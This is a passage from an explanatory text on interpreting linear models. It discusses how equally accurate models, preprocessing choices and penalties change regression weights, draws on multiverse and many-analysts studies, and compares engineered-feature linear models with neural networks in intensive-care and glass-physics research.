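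For many importance measures, the analyst must also state a limit on how much an input's importance could differ between groups because their data differ. Linear weights don't require this second limit, since a weight is the same whichever data the model is applied to.

The flu example shows how wide the resulting range can be. Suppose nobody recorded age. The true weight on vaccination is −10 points among old people and −2 among young people. Applied to everybody, the model for old people has a squared error about 12% higher than that of the best vaccination-only model, so the analyst has to allow at least that much extra error to include it. The enlarged set then contains weights from about −17 to +19 points. This range includes both true weights, but she can't tell from it whether the vaccine helps.

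Donnelly and colleagues got more useful results with small decision trees. They altered four real datasets so that they knew each input's true importance, and the ranges they calculated contained the true value at least 80% of the time, as intended. These tests used the correct values of both limits, which an analyst would have to guess. They then applied the method to the external risk score in the FICO data, which every near-optimal tree relied on. The best tree had an error of 29%. Raising the allowed error to 32% was enough to admit a tree that did not use the score, even with the second limit set to zero. They concluded that a lender might be able to replace the score with other information that is easier to explain to applicants.

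### Choosing among equally good models

Breiman thought that the Rashomon effect undermined the practice of learning about the world from a fitted model. Two statisticians could each fit a model that passed careful checks, yet reach different conclusions about nature. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, sees the effect as an opportunity. If many models predict equally well, people who know the subject can choose one that makes sense to them, treats groups fairly or follows a known rule, for example that risk should never fall as debts rise. Rudin and colleagues argue that listing all the good models makes this choice much easier, because an expert can look through them instead of asking for a new model after each objection.

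Practitioners have long been able to choose among equally accurate models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Engineers could comment on a logistic regression in a way they couldn't on a more complex model.

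Whoever chooses between equally accurate models also chooses the explanation. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that models with indistinguishable accuracy can process the data in substantially different ways. In the two-input example, an engineer who expects both inputs to raise the outcome can choose weights of 0.30 and 0.30, with an R² of 0.35. A colleague who thinks x₂ mostly records noise can choose 1.30 and −0.70, with an R² of 0.37. If each then cites the weights as evidence for the belief that guided the choice, their reasoning is circular. A lender could also deliberately choose the model that yields the least embarrassing explanation for refusing a loan.

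As a partial answer, Rudin recommends an interpretable model for making predictions and other methods, such as measuring variable importance across many good models, for learning how the data arose. An interpretable model is enough for an applicant who only wants to know how the lender calculated her score, however the lender chose the model. But it doesn't allow the lender to claim that the model's weights are findings about borrowers.

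An expert's choice can also add information. If physics requires both weights to be positive, a model with two positive weights has more support than its accuracy alone provides. The analyst should give the physics as her reason for the signs, because with the 10% margin the data would also have allowed a weight of −2.48 on x₂.

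## Scaling, coding and other preprocessing choices

After choosing the inputs, an analyst still has to decide how to represent them. She may convert feet to metres, subtract 50 from age, take logarithms, sort people into categories or fill in missing values. Some of these steps only re-express the inputs, so least squares makes the same predictions, while others change the fitted function. The weights can change in either case, so a changed weight does not show that the fitted function has changed.

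### Same predictions, different weights

Least squares picks the best-fitting formula from all weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. Rescaling the inputs, shifting them or combining them linearly in a reversible way leaves the same formulas available, so the predictions stay the same. This is true even of whitening, which replaces every input.

Changing a unit is the simplest case. The apartment model adds $1,000 per square foot. A square metre contains 10.764 square feet, so the same model in metric units adds $10,764 per square metre.

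Shifting the origin of an input, for example by counting age from 50, usually changes only the intercept. It changes other weights too if the model contains an interaction, which is an input made by multiplying two others. Suppose x is the dose of a drug and the fitted model is

ŷ = 10 − 3x + 0.2 × age + 0.1 × x × age

The slope of x is −3 + 0.1 × age. Now let a be the number of years above 50, so that age = a + 50. Substituting gives

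ŷ = 20 + 2x + 0.2a + 0.1 × x × a

The weight on the dose has changed from −3 to +2, but both formulas make the same prediction for everyone. For example, both predict 20 for a 40-year-old who takes a dose of 2. The −3 is the slope for a newborn and the +2 is the slope for a 50-year-old. If everyone in the sample is between 20 and 80, nobody in it has a slope of −3. Similarly, a significance test on the weight tests whether the dose matters at age 0 in the first formula and at age 50 in the second. The analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the slope at several ages, such as −1 at 20, zero at 30 and +5 at 80.

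Categories such as occupation enter a linear model as columns of zeros and ones, one per category. Analysts normally leave out one category, called the reference, so each remaining weight is a difference from it. The scikit-learn wage tutorial keeps all six occupations, and its very small ridge penalty makes their weights average zero. The other two columns in the table below follow from those weights by subtraction.

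| Occupation | No reference | Service as reference | Management as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0 |
| Professional | 0.072 | 0.163 | −0.019 |
| Clerical | 0.000 | 0.091 | −0.090 |
| Other | −0.025 | 0.066 | −0.116 |
| Sales | −0.047 | 0.044 | −0.137 |
| Service | −0.091 | 0 | −0.182 |

The gap between any two occupations is the same in every column, but someone who read only the first column might conclude that clerical work is unrelated to wages. Since the model fits log wages, the other columns mean that clerical workers earn 23% more than comparable service workers and 19% less than comparable managers.

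### Why a penalty makes units matter

Ridge and lasso penalise large weights, and the size of a weight depends on its unit. For a single input with variance v and a ridge penalty α,

ridge weight = least-squares weight × v / (v + α)

Suppose an analyst predicts people's body mass from their height, and least squares gives a coefficient of 80 kilograms per metre. Height has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, so its variance is 0.01 square metres, or 100 square centimetres. She then adds a ridge penalty of 0.01, which multiplies the coefficient by variance / (variance + penalty). If she measures height in metres, this factor is 0.01/0.02, which halves the coefficient to 40 kilograms per metre. If she uses centimetres, the factor is 100/100.01, and the coefficient stays at almost exactly 0.8 kilograms per centimetre.

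For someone 20 centimetres taller than average, one of these two models predicts a mass 8 kilograms above average and the other predicts 16. Switching to centimetres makes the coefficient 100 times smaller and its square 10,000 times smaller, so the same penalty hardly affects it. With the lasso, the choice of unit can determine whether an input stays in the model at all, as probably happened with the default penalty that Guidotti and Ruggieri used.

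With a penalty, moving a variable's zero point or changing the reference category can also change the fit. In the drug example, the dose's weight is 9 when age is measured from birth and 4 when it is measured from 50. A ridge penalty depends on the size of that weight, so the two versions no longer give the same fit. When the lasso sets an occupation's weight to zero, it merges that occupation with the reference, so the choice of reference affects which occupations the lasso can merge in this way.

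### What standardising fixes and what it costs

The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Height then becomes the same column of numbers whether it was measured in metres or centimetres.

But standardising is only one of several ways to remove the units. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, compared standardising with dividing each input by its largest absolute value, which users often prefer when most entries are zero. They fitted the lasso to four public datasets, chose the penalty by cross-validation each time, and converted the weights back to the original units. In a housing dataset, switching from standardising to the alternative changed one weight from −1.4 to −0.78 and another from 0.27 to 0. In a dataset of chemical compounds, the five inputs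 with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero under the alternative.

Dividing by the largest value also makes the result depend on a single observation. If the highest income in a sample is $100,000, adding one person who earns $1 million makes everyone else's scaled income ten times smaller. The lasso or ridge penalty then shrinks the income coefficient much more strongly.

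Even after standardising, a penalty can shrink equal effects of yes-or-no inputs by different amounts, because an input's standard deviation depends on how common a yes is. Suppose there are two uncorrelated inputs, and a yes on either raises the outcome by 1. Half the people have a yes on the first, and 1% have one on the second. The standard deviations are 0.5 and just under 0.1, so these are also the standardised weights before any penalty. A lasso penalty of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each weight, stopping at zero. Back in the original units, the common input has a weight of 0.8 and the rare one has a weight of 0.

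This hardly harms the predictions, since the rare input affects one person in a hundred, but it matters a great deal to a doctor if that input is a dangerous allergy. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing yes-or-no inputs by their variance instead of their standard deviation removes the discrepancy for the lasso, and both weights in this example become 0.9. For ridge, dividing by the standard deviation is enough. Both scalings make the estimated weights vary more from sample to sample. For the elastic net, which combines both penalties, no scaling of the inputs works, so the analyst has to adjust the penalty on each input instead.

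Standardising has another drawback, with or without a penalty. A standardised weight is the change in the prediction per standard deviation of the input, so it depends on who is in the sample. In the wage survey, each year of schooling adds 0.055 to the predicted log wage, and schooling has a standard deviation of 2.6 years, so its standardised weight is 0.143. If a second survey covered only workers with similar schooling, with a standard deviation of one year, the same formula would give schooling a standardised weight of 0.055. Schooling would seem to matter less than half as much, even though each year still added the same amount to the predicted log wage.

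### How scaling reorders the wage weights

The table shows some of the tutorial's weights, along with each weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its input across the 534 workers in the full wage survey.

| Input | Weight | Standard deviation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a union member | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Male | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Schooling (years) | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
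| Experience (years) | 0.035 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.031 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

Before scaling, union membership has the largest weight in the model, and age has one of the smaller ones. After scaling, experience and age have by far the largest weights, followed by schooling. The scikit-learn tutorial says of the scaled weights that "we can safely compare them".

That is too optimistic, because these inputs cannot vary separately. The earlier rule that experience equals age minus schooling minus six also fits the full survey's averages to within 0.01 years. Each year a worker ages while staying in work also adds a year of experience, so the log wage rises by 0.035 − 0.031 = 0.004, or about 0.05 over twelve years. Of two workers the same age, the one with 2.6 more years of schooling has 2.6 fewer years of experience, and the net difference in log wage is again about 0.05. Both differences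 are about as large as the scaled figures for union membership and sex, so age and experience appear dominant only because their scaled figures describe changes that don't occur.

In the tutorial, some of the model's 25 refits to different subsets of the workers give age a positive weight and experience a negative one, while others do the reverse. Scaling by the standard deviation cannot prevent these sign changes.

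The tutorial then standardises the three numerical inputs and uses cross-validation to select a ridge penalty of 10. The weights on age and experience are now both positive, and the predictions are about as accurate as before. However, the yes-or-no columns stay unscaled, so the penalty shrinks their weights more. Scikit-learn adds the penalty to the total squared error, so with about 400 training workers a penalty of 10 corresponds to 0.025 in the ridge formula above. If the inputs were uncorrelated, this would shrink a standardised input's weight by 2%, the union weight by 15%, and the weight of an occupation with 5% of the workers by 34%. An analyst comparing occupations in this model would be comparing weights shrunk by different amounts.

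### Steps that change the fitted function

Taking the logarithm of a feature changes the shape of its relationship with the prediction. If a model uses income directly, each extra dollar has the same effect, whereas if it uses the logarithm of income, each doubling has the same effect. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 then changes the prediction as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Rescaling the weights cannot convert one model into the other.

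Taking the logarithm of the outcome can even reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose two workers in one firm earn $10 and $90 an hour, and two in another firm both earn $40. The average wage is $10 higher in the first firm, so a model of wages gives that firm a positive weight relative to the second. But its average log wage is lower, equivalent to a wage of $30, so a model of log wages gives it a negative weight. Both weights are correct, but they describe different averages, and the $90 wage has less influence on the average of the logs.

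Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often use log(1 + x), which makes the unit matter even without a penalty. Going from zero to $1,000 of income has three times the effect of going from $1,000 to $10,000 if income is measured in dollars, but only 0.4 times the effect if it is measured in thousands of dollars.

Binning replaces a number with a category, such as "over 40". Suppose a sample contains equally many people aged 30, 50 and 70, with average outcomes of 2, 0 and 2. If the analyst splits them at 40, the older group averages 1 and the younger group 2, so the weight on "over 40" is −1. If she splits them at 60, the weight on "over 60" is +1. If she keeps age as a number, its weight is zero. A reader couldn't tell from any of the three models that the outcome is lowest in middle age.

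Removing outliers can have an equally large effect in a small sample. If x is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in five observations, and y is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, least squares gives x a weight of −0.2. Without the last observation, the weight is +1. The analyst should remove that observation if it was a typing error, but if it was real, it may be the only evidence that the relationship reverses at high values of x.

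Imputation means filling in missing values, and the flu data from earlier show how much the method matters. With everyone's age group known, the weight on vaccination is −6 percentage points. Suppose the age group is missing for a random half of the people. Many analysts would fill the gaps with the average, which is 0.5 because half the people are old. The weight on vaccination then becomes −1.6 points, because the model can adjust for age only among people whose age group is known. If more than about 76% of the age groups were missing, the weight would be positive.

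The analyst can impute age group better by using each person's vaccination status. Since 80% of vaccinated people are old, she can fill their missing values with 0.8, and those of unvaccinated people with 0.2. The weight is then −6 again. Dropping everyone with a missing age group also gives −6 on average, but uses only half the data. Neither method would be reliable if, for example, old people who caught flu were less likely to report their age.

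### Reprocessing one dataset in many ways

Real analyses combine several of these steps. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026), a guide for researchers, describes the choices at each step as often defensible but rarely grounded in strong theory. A multiverse analysis repeats the same analysis on every reasonable version of the data.

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed two surveys about the menstrual cycle, religion and politics. The original researchers had reported that fertile days were associated with lower religiosity among single women and higher religiosity among women in relationships. In a linear model, this claim corresponds to the weight on the interaction between fertility and relationship status.

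Steegen and colleagues kept the statistical model fixed and varied five data preparation steps. They used five definitions of high and low fertility, up to three ways to estimate the next period, three ways to classify relationships, and two rules for excluding women. They took many of the alternatives from other papers by the same researchers. Removing inconsistent combinations left 120 versions of the first survey's data and 210 of the second's.

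| Outcome | Versions of the data | Share with a significant interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second survey | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 210 | 57% |

The original paper reported a p-value of 0.012 for religiosity in the first survey, but only seven of the 120 versions gave a value below 0.05. The inputs were the same in every version, so all the variation comes from preprocessing.

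Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer option on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". For social attitudes, the interaction was nearly always significant if women who chose it counted as single, and never if they counted as being in a relationship. The rules for excluding women mattered less, at least for religiosity in the second survey. Steegen and colleagues conclude that clearer wording would have removed the choice of how to classify these women and cut the number of versions to 40 and 70.

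The study reports p-values instead of weights, so it is hard to tell how much the weights changed. A p-value can cross 0.05 while the weight barely changes, especially if a rule for preparing the data also removes people. The original definition of fertility excluded women on certain days of their cycle, and the reported tests imply that only 163 of the 275 women in the first survey remained. Still, p-values for social attitudes in the second survey ranged from almost 0 to 0.99, which is more than a slight shift around 0.05.

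### Many analysts with one dataset

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same records of soccer players and referees. Each team chose its own way to test whether dark-skinned players get more red cards. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive relationship, and the other nine found no significant one.

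A few extreme estimates make the disagreement look larger than it is. The estimate of 2.93 had a confidence interval from 0.11 to 78.66. Without the lowest estimate and the two highest, the estimates range from 0.96 to 1.71.

This study is often cited as evidence about analytic choices in general, but it reveals less about preprocessing than Steegen's does because the organisers had already assembled the table and had two people rate each player's skin tone from photographs. They also converted the five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 so that the teams' results would be comparable. The median odds ratio of 1.31 therefore compares the darkest rating with the lightest. The equivalent odds ratio for one step on the original scale would be 1.07.

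The teams differed mainly in their statistical methods and their inputs, of which they used 21 different sets. One team leader found that including a player's league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. League and club were known only at the time of data collection, while the red cards came from whole careers, so the organisers asked the ten teams that had used these inputs to refit their models without them. Outliers seem to have mattered less. One team found that five outliers strongly affected its result, but other teams checked theirs and found no such effect.

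The choice of inputs can't explain all of the spread in the odds ratios, because three teams that used only skin tone and the number of games as inputs got 1.38, 1.39 and 1.71. The first two estimates came from regressions and agree closely, while the third came from a clustering method. Three teams are too few to establish how much of the overall spread is due to the inputs.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows that attributing differences between teams' estimates to their decisions can be unreliable even with more teams. It tried to explain these differences among human teams using 15 coded decisions about the outcome, measurement, sample and model. With 20 teams instead of 71, the share of between-team variation that the decisions seemed to explain became unstable and rose to about 81%.

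Researchers can now use AI agents to run many more analyses. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) includes the soccer data and gives each agent a fixed definition of the quantity to estimate, which allows controlled experiments on how agents analyze data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reanalyses published studies and identifies the choices that decide each result. In one finance study, 95% of the analyses agreed on the sign of the effect, but only 17% supported the finding. The decisive choices were a rule for cleaning the sample and the method for calculating uncertainty with few independent groups. Changing that method can overturn a finding without changing any weight.

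Machine-learning researchers usually measure disagreement between predictions instead. *Data as a Lever* (2025) treats many data-preparation decisions as choices between neighbouring datasets and examines how they affect disagreement within a Rashomon set. One of its measures, ambiguity, is the share of test cases for which two models in the set give conflicting predictions. This is useful to an applicant who wants to know whether another equally good model would have approved her loan. But it cannot detect a change in a model's weights that leaves its predictions the same. For example, the wage model predicts the same pay for every professional whether the reference category is service work or management, although the weight on professional work is 0.163 in one version and −0.019 in the other.

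## Why linear models need engineered features to compete on accuracy

In the previous section, people aged 30, 50 and 70 had average outcomes of 2, 0 and 2, and a linear model gave age a weight of zero. No other weight would have helped, because a weighted sum of raw inputs changes at a constant rate as one input increases, so it cannot fall and then rise. The analyst can let the model represent this pattern by adding an engineered feature, an input that a person or program computes from the raw measurements.

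### What a weighted sum cannot express

For a U-shaped relationship like this one, the square of age is enough. With both age and its square as inputs, least squares fits the three averages exactly:

ŷ = 12.5 − 0.5 × age + 0.005 × age²

The analyst doesn't need to know where the low point is. The weights put it at 0.5 / (2 × 0.005) = 50.

A threshold causes a different problem. Suppose a drug has no effect below a dose of 3 and its full effect from there on, so doses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give outcomes of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Least squares gives the dose a weight of 0.4 and predicts −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. An indicator for doses of at least 3 gets a weight of 1 and fits every outcome exactly.

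The third case is an outcome that depends on whether two inputs agree. Suppose there are two infections and two drugs, and each drug cures a different infection. We code one infection as 1 and the other as −1, give each drug the same code as the infection it cures, and code the outcome as 1 for a cure and −1 for no cure. Whatever the weights, a linear model's predictions for the two matching combinations add up to 2w₀, because everything except the intercept w₀ cancels. The predictions for the two mismatched combinations also add up to 2w₀. But the outcomes add up to 2 for the matches and −2 for the mismatches, so no weights can fit them. Logistic regression fails for the same reason, since it would need positive log-odds for both matches and negative log-odds for both mismatches. Computer scientists call this pattern exclusive-or. Adding the product of the two codes as a feature solves the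 problem, because the product is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't.

After each repair, the prediction is still a weighted sum, so the model is linear in its weights and least squares fits it in the usual way. The engineer has put the nonlinearity into the inputs, which makes the model somewhat harder to read, as the next section discusses.

These failures reduce accuracy by different amounts. Without the extra feature, the linear model explains none of the variance in the age example. It also explains none in the drug example if all four combinations are equally common. But it explains 80% in the dose example, because a straight line is a fair approximation to a relationship that only goes up.

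Some accuracy measures would not show even that loss. One is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which medical researchers often report. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so only the order of the scores matters. If risk depends on one input and never falls as that input rises, a logistic regression with a positive weight ranks patients as well as possible, so no other model can have a higher AUC in a large sample, even if the risk jumps sharply.

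### Leaving the features to a program

Flexible models build the equivalent of these features during training. A decision tree learns its thresholds from the data, and by splitting on both drug and infection, it can represent a drug effect that depends on the infection. In a typical neural network, the earlier layers compute the inputs to the last layer, which is itself a linear model.

A program can also generate features for an ordinary linear model. The simplest method is to add the square of every input and the product of every pair. With 13 inputs, this adds 91 columns. With 936 inputs, the number in a study described below, there are 437,580 products of two different inputs and about 136 million products of three. With only a few thousand patients, many of these columns would seem useful by chance. The analyst would need a penalty or an automatic selection procedure, either of which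 can make the weights unstable. An expert who knows which combinations are plausible can avoid most of the search.

### Diagnosing children in intensive care

Lipton's claim that linear models need heavily engineered inputs rests on *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (Lipton, Kale and Wetzel, 2016). The researchers used records of 10,401 stays in the intensive-care unit of Children's Hospital Los Angeles. The records contained 13 variables, such as heart rate, temperature and blood glucose, which the researchers averaged within each hour. The task was to predict which of 128 diagnoses physicians had given each patient. Patients had about two diagnoses on average.

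The study compared logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) and a recurrent neural network. The first two need a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers gave them the hourly values from three 12-hour windows at the beginning, middle and end of the stay, with an indicator for each value that showed whether it was missing, for a total of 936 inputs. The recurrent network reads the hours in order and carries information forward, so it can handle a stay of any length.

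The researchers then replaced the hourly values with 1,040 engineered features. They computed 12 summaries of each variable, including its average, maximum, minimum and trend, and eight descriptions of when staff had measured it. They did this for the whole stay and for three parts of it.

| Model | Micro AUC, hourly values | Micro AUC, engineered features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.847 |
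| Multilayer perceptron | 0.842 | 0.867 |
| Best recurrent network | 0.873 | – |

Feature engineering closed 47% of the gap in micro AUC between logistic regression and the recurrent network, but the share depends on the measure. Micro AUC pools all diagnoses, so a model can score 0.713 using only how common each diagnosis is. When the researchers computed the AUC separately for each diagnosis and averaged them, engineering closed 38% of the gap. When each model suggested ten diagnoses per patient, an average of 1.05 were correct for logistic regression with hourly values, 1.17 with engineered features, and 1.22 for the recurrent network, so engineering closed 71% of the gap.

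Feature engineering improved the multilayer perceptron about as much as it improved logistic regression. Without engineered features, the perceptron did slightly worse than logistic regression did with them. Linear models were therefore not the only ones that needed engineered features on these data. The recurrent network differed from both because it could process sequences. Nonlinearity also mattered, since the perceptron outperformed logistic regression by 0.020 when both had the same engineered features.

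The engineered features did more than supply nonlinearity. In a 12-hour window without gaps, six of the 12 summaries are themselves weighted sums of the hourly values: the first value, the last value, their difference, the average, and the slope and intercept of a fitted line. Logistic regression could already have formed these from the hourly inputs. Supplying them directly still helps because the model can estimate one weight on a trend more reliably than 12 hourly weights, which matters here because some of the diagnoses had only about 50 cases in the whole dataset. The engineered features also covered the entire stay, while the hourly inputs left out part of any stay longer than 36 hours, so some of the gain may have come from using more data.

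The study used one split of the data and the networks available at the time, so it is better evidence about why the gap arose than about how large it would be today.

### What a missingness indicator does in a linear model

Staff in the unit typically recorded heart rate about once an hour but did blood tests about once a day, so most hourly blood test values were missing. The gaps are informative because doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. Lipton and colleagues filled the gaps with either zeros or the last recorded value, then added an indicator m, which is 1 for a filled-in value and 0 for a measured one.

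With zeros in the gaps, a variable x and its indicator together contribute

wx + θm

to the weighted sum, where w and θ are their weights. A measured value contributes wx. A missing value has x = 0 and m = 1, so it contributes θ, which is exactly what a measured value of

x* = θ / w

would have contributed. The linear model has in effect replaced every missing value with the same number.

Suppose heart rate has a weight w of 0.02 per beat per minute and its missingness indicator has a weight θ of 1.6. If the analyst fills missing values with zero, a missing heart rate counts as θ/w = 80 beats per minute, regardless of the patient's earlier readings or blood pressure. If the analyst uses the last reading instead, the contribution becomes w × (last reading + θ/w), so the indicator can only add a fixed amount to that reading.

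In a network, the effect of a missing value can depend on the rest of the record. Lipton and colleagues give the example of one patient whose heart rate is missing because she went for a walk and another whose missing heart rate signals an emergency. A linear model can distinguish the two only if an engineer adds a suitable product of features, as in the drug example. If the product of the missingness indicator and an indicator for low blood pressure has a weight of 1.2, a missing heart rate counts as 80 beats per minute when blood pressure is normal and (1.6 + 1.2) / 0.02 = 140 when it is low.

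The measured gains only partly match this account. When zeros replaced the missing values, adding the indicators raised the micro AUC by 0.004 for logistic regression, 0.012 for the multilayer perceptron and 0.007 for the recurrent network. When the last recorded value replaced them, logistic regression and the perceptron each gained 0.004, while the recurrent network gained 0.009.

Features engineered to describe missing values helped logistic regression more, raising its micro AUC by 0.008. One was the standard deviation of the missingness indicator, which is largest when a variable is missing exactly half the time. Like the square of age, it lets the model treat the middle of a range differently from both ends.

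A logistic regression trained only on these descriptions had a micro AUC of 0.819, and one trained on the hourly measurements, without information about gaps, had 0.820. Knowing which tests doctors had ordered, and when, was about as useful as knowing the results in that form. But a model that relies on doctors' habits may fail if those habits change, and Lipton and colleagues warn that using the model could itself change them.

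### Where logistic regression keeps up

Rudin rejects the idea that accuracy generally requires a complex model. She writes that on structured data with meaningful features, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules "after preprocessing". This is compatible with Lipton's claim that linear models need engineered inputs to approach a network's accuracy, because Rudin is comparing models after analysts have built good inputs. The two disagree about whether those inputs are still meaningful.

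Rudin and her colleagues built meaningful features from data on New York's electrical grid, which included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. They developed these features over several rounds of interpreting a model and reprocessing the data. The most accurate models they found were short ones that used these features.

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*) searched for studies published between January 2016 and August 2017 that compared logistic regression with more flexible methods for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They found 71, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs, and extracted 282 comparisons of AUC. They rated a comparison at high risk of bias if, for example, the two methods had used different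 inputs or the study had not clearly tested its models on separate data.

The reviewers converted each AUC to log-odds and averaged the differences between flexible methods and logistic regression. The average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18) in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, and 0.34 in favor of flexible methods in the other 137. If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, a difference of 0.34 gives the flexible method an AUC of 0.85, while the interval for the low-risk comparisons corresponds to AUCs from 0.77 to 0.83. Much of the apparent advantage of flexible methods in this literature may therefore come from flawed comparisons.

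On the same scale, the recurrent network in the intensive-care study beat logistic regression with hourly values by 0.38. The review's results make an average gap that large unlikely for the kind of data it covers, but they don't rule out an average gap of 0.16, which was the perceptron's lead over logistic regression when both had engineered features.

Feature engineering does not explain why logistic regression kept up with the more flexible methods. Only seven of the 71 studies clearly examined whether an input had a nonlinear effect in the logistic regression, and 63 did not mention interactions. The relationships may have been nearly linear, or at least have only risen or only fallen, which the AUC would hardly distinguish from linear. Alternatively, the samples may have been too small for the flexible methods to detect curves. The median study had only eight events (patients with the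 rarer outcome) per candidate input. The review does not establish which explanation is correct.

The review also provides little evidence about the kinds of data on which networks do best, because it excluded models that made predictions for individual images or signals and models of high-dimensional data. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used networks with a single hidden layer.

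Other medical comparisons have had similar results. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will not recover well even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. The regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and the machine-learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). Small samples and overfitting are likely reasons for the poor results, according to the review. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults receiving treatment for HIV, logistic regression ranked patients slightly better than the other main models, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

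The evidence from outside medicine is more mixed. Logistic regression was slightly more accurate than boosted trees on the FICO data, but one of the inputs was an external risk score, so somebody had presumably already done much of the feature engineering. In Guidotti and Ruggieri's experiment, linear models did worse than trees and rules, though probably in part because the classes were coded as integers.

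### How physicists matched a graph neural network

Sharma and colleagues write that, with expert knowledge, linear models can match deep networks even on difficult physics problems. They cite three papers on simulated glass-forming liquids, all co-authored by Laura Filion and Frank Smallenburg. As in the glass studies described earlier, the task is to predict each particle's average movement from the particles' starting positions.

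In 2020, Victor Bapst and colleagues beat all earlier methods on this task with a graph neural network of about 70,000 parameters. The network treats each particle as a node, links it to its neighbours, and repeatedly updates each particle's computed values using those of its neighbours. Boattini, Smallenburg and Filion (2021), in *Averaging local structure to predict the dynamic propensity in supercooled liquids*, suspected that the network's advantage came from this exchange of information. Earlier methods had used only features centred on the particle itself.

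They tested the idea by building the exchange into the inputs of a ridge regression. They first described each particle's surroundings with 392 features, of which 200 measured density and 192 measured symmetry. For the density at distance r, a neighbour at distance d counts as

exp(−(d − r)² / 2δ²)

which is 1 when d equals r and falls quickly towards zero on either side, at a rate set by δ. They then averaged every feature over the nearby particles, giving closer ones more weight, and averaged those averages once more. This made 1,176 features in all, and an ordinary workstation could fit the model in seconds.

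Without the averages, ridge regression was about as accurate as the best earlier linear method. The first round of averaging improved it considerably and the second slightly. With both, it closely matched the graph neural network at every time scale. Most of the features were unnecessary. When the researchers selected them one at a time, six were enough to beat the earlier linear method, which had used 440, and accuracy hardly improved beyond about 100 features.

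A more flexible model would not necessarily have got more out of these features. Alkemade, Boattini and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing machine learning techniques for predicting glassy dynamics*, gave a similar set of 1,062 features to a linear regression, a standard neural network and a graph neural network. All three were nearly equally accurate, and the linear regression was orders of magnitude faster to train. In the intensive-care study, however, a neural network outperformed logistic regression even when both used the same engineered features.

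The models still predicted movement poorly during the period when each particle in such a liquid rattles around in a cage formed by its neighbours. Alkemade, Smallenburg and Filion (2023), in *Improving the prediction of glassy dynamics by pinpointing the local cage*, reasoned that movement at this stage should depend mainly on how far a particle starts from the centre of its cage. To find the centre, they ran a short simulation in which no particle could leave its cage, and averaged each particle's position. The distance from the starting point to this centre had a correlation above 0.8 with movement in all three liquids they studied. For this period, that single feature predicted movement better than the earlier linear model with about 1,000 features. A linear regression that combined this distance with descriptions of the starting positions and the cages outperformed advanced nonlinear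 methods over a wide range of time scales.

*Roadmap on machine learning glassy dynamics* (Jung, Alkemade and colleagues, 2023) later compared the leading methods on shared data and found that the ridge regression with cage features was best only at shorter times. At longer times the best method was a graph neural network designed to reflect that rotating a liquid does not change its physics, although the other advanced methods were close behind. The ridge regression had 2,775 parameters and took minutes to train, while the graph networks had more than 50,000 and took hours. The linear model could be this simple largely because its features came from a simulation of the cages. That simulation had to be run for each new arrangement of particles, so a prediction took hours, compared with seconds for the networks.

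These papers show that a linear model can match a deep network on raw spatial data, where one would expect a network to have the advantage. They don't show how often this is possible. The physicists understood the mechanics of their problem well and had a successful network to learn from.

### Which data show the gap

In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a viewpoint article that draws on earlier comparisons, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that no method is best for every dataset. They write that clinical tables tend to favour logistic regression because such tables contain few patients, noisy measurements and a small number of clinically meaningful inputs, most with roughly linear effects. Flexible methods, they argue, do better with images, text and signals, and with large datasets that contain many interacting inputs or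 measurements over time.

The intensive-care records are clinical data, but they belong with the second group. A single hourly heart rate is weak evidence for a diagnosis, and much of the information lies in trends, extremes and gaps. Similarly, a particle's coordinate is uninformative without the positions of its neighbours. In a typical clinical table, someone has already condensed the raw observations into quantities such as a diagnosis or a risk score, so a linear model benefits from feature engineering that the analyst never had to do.

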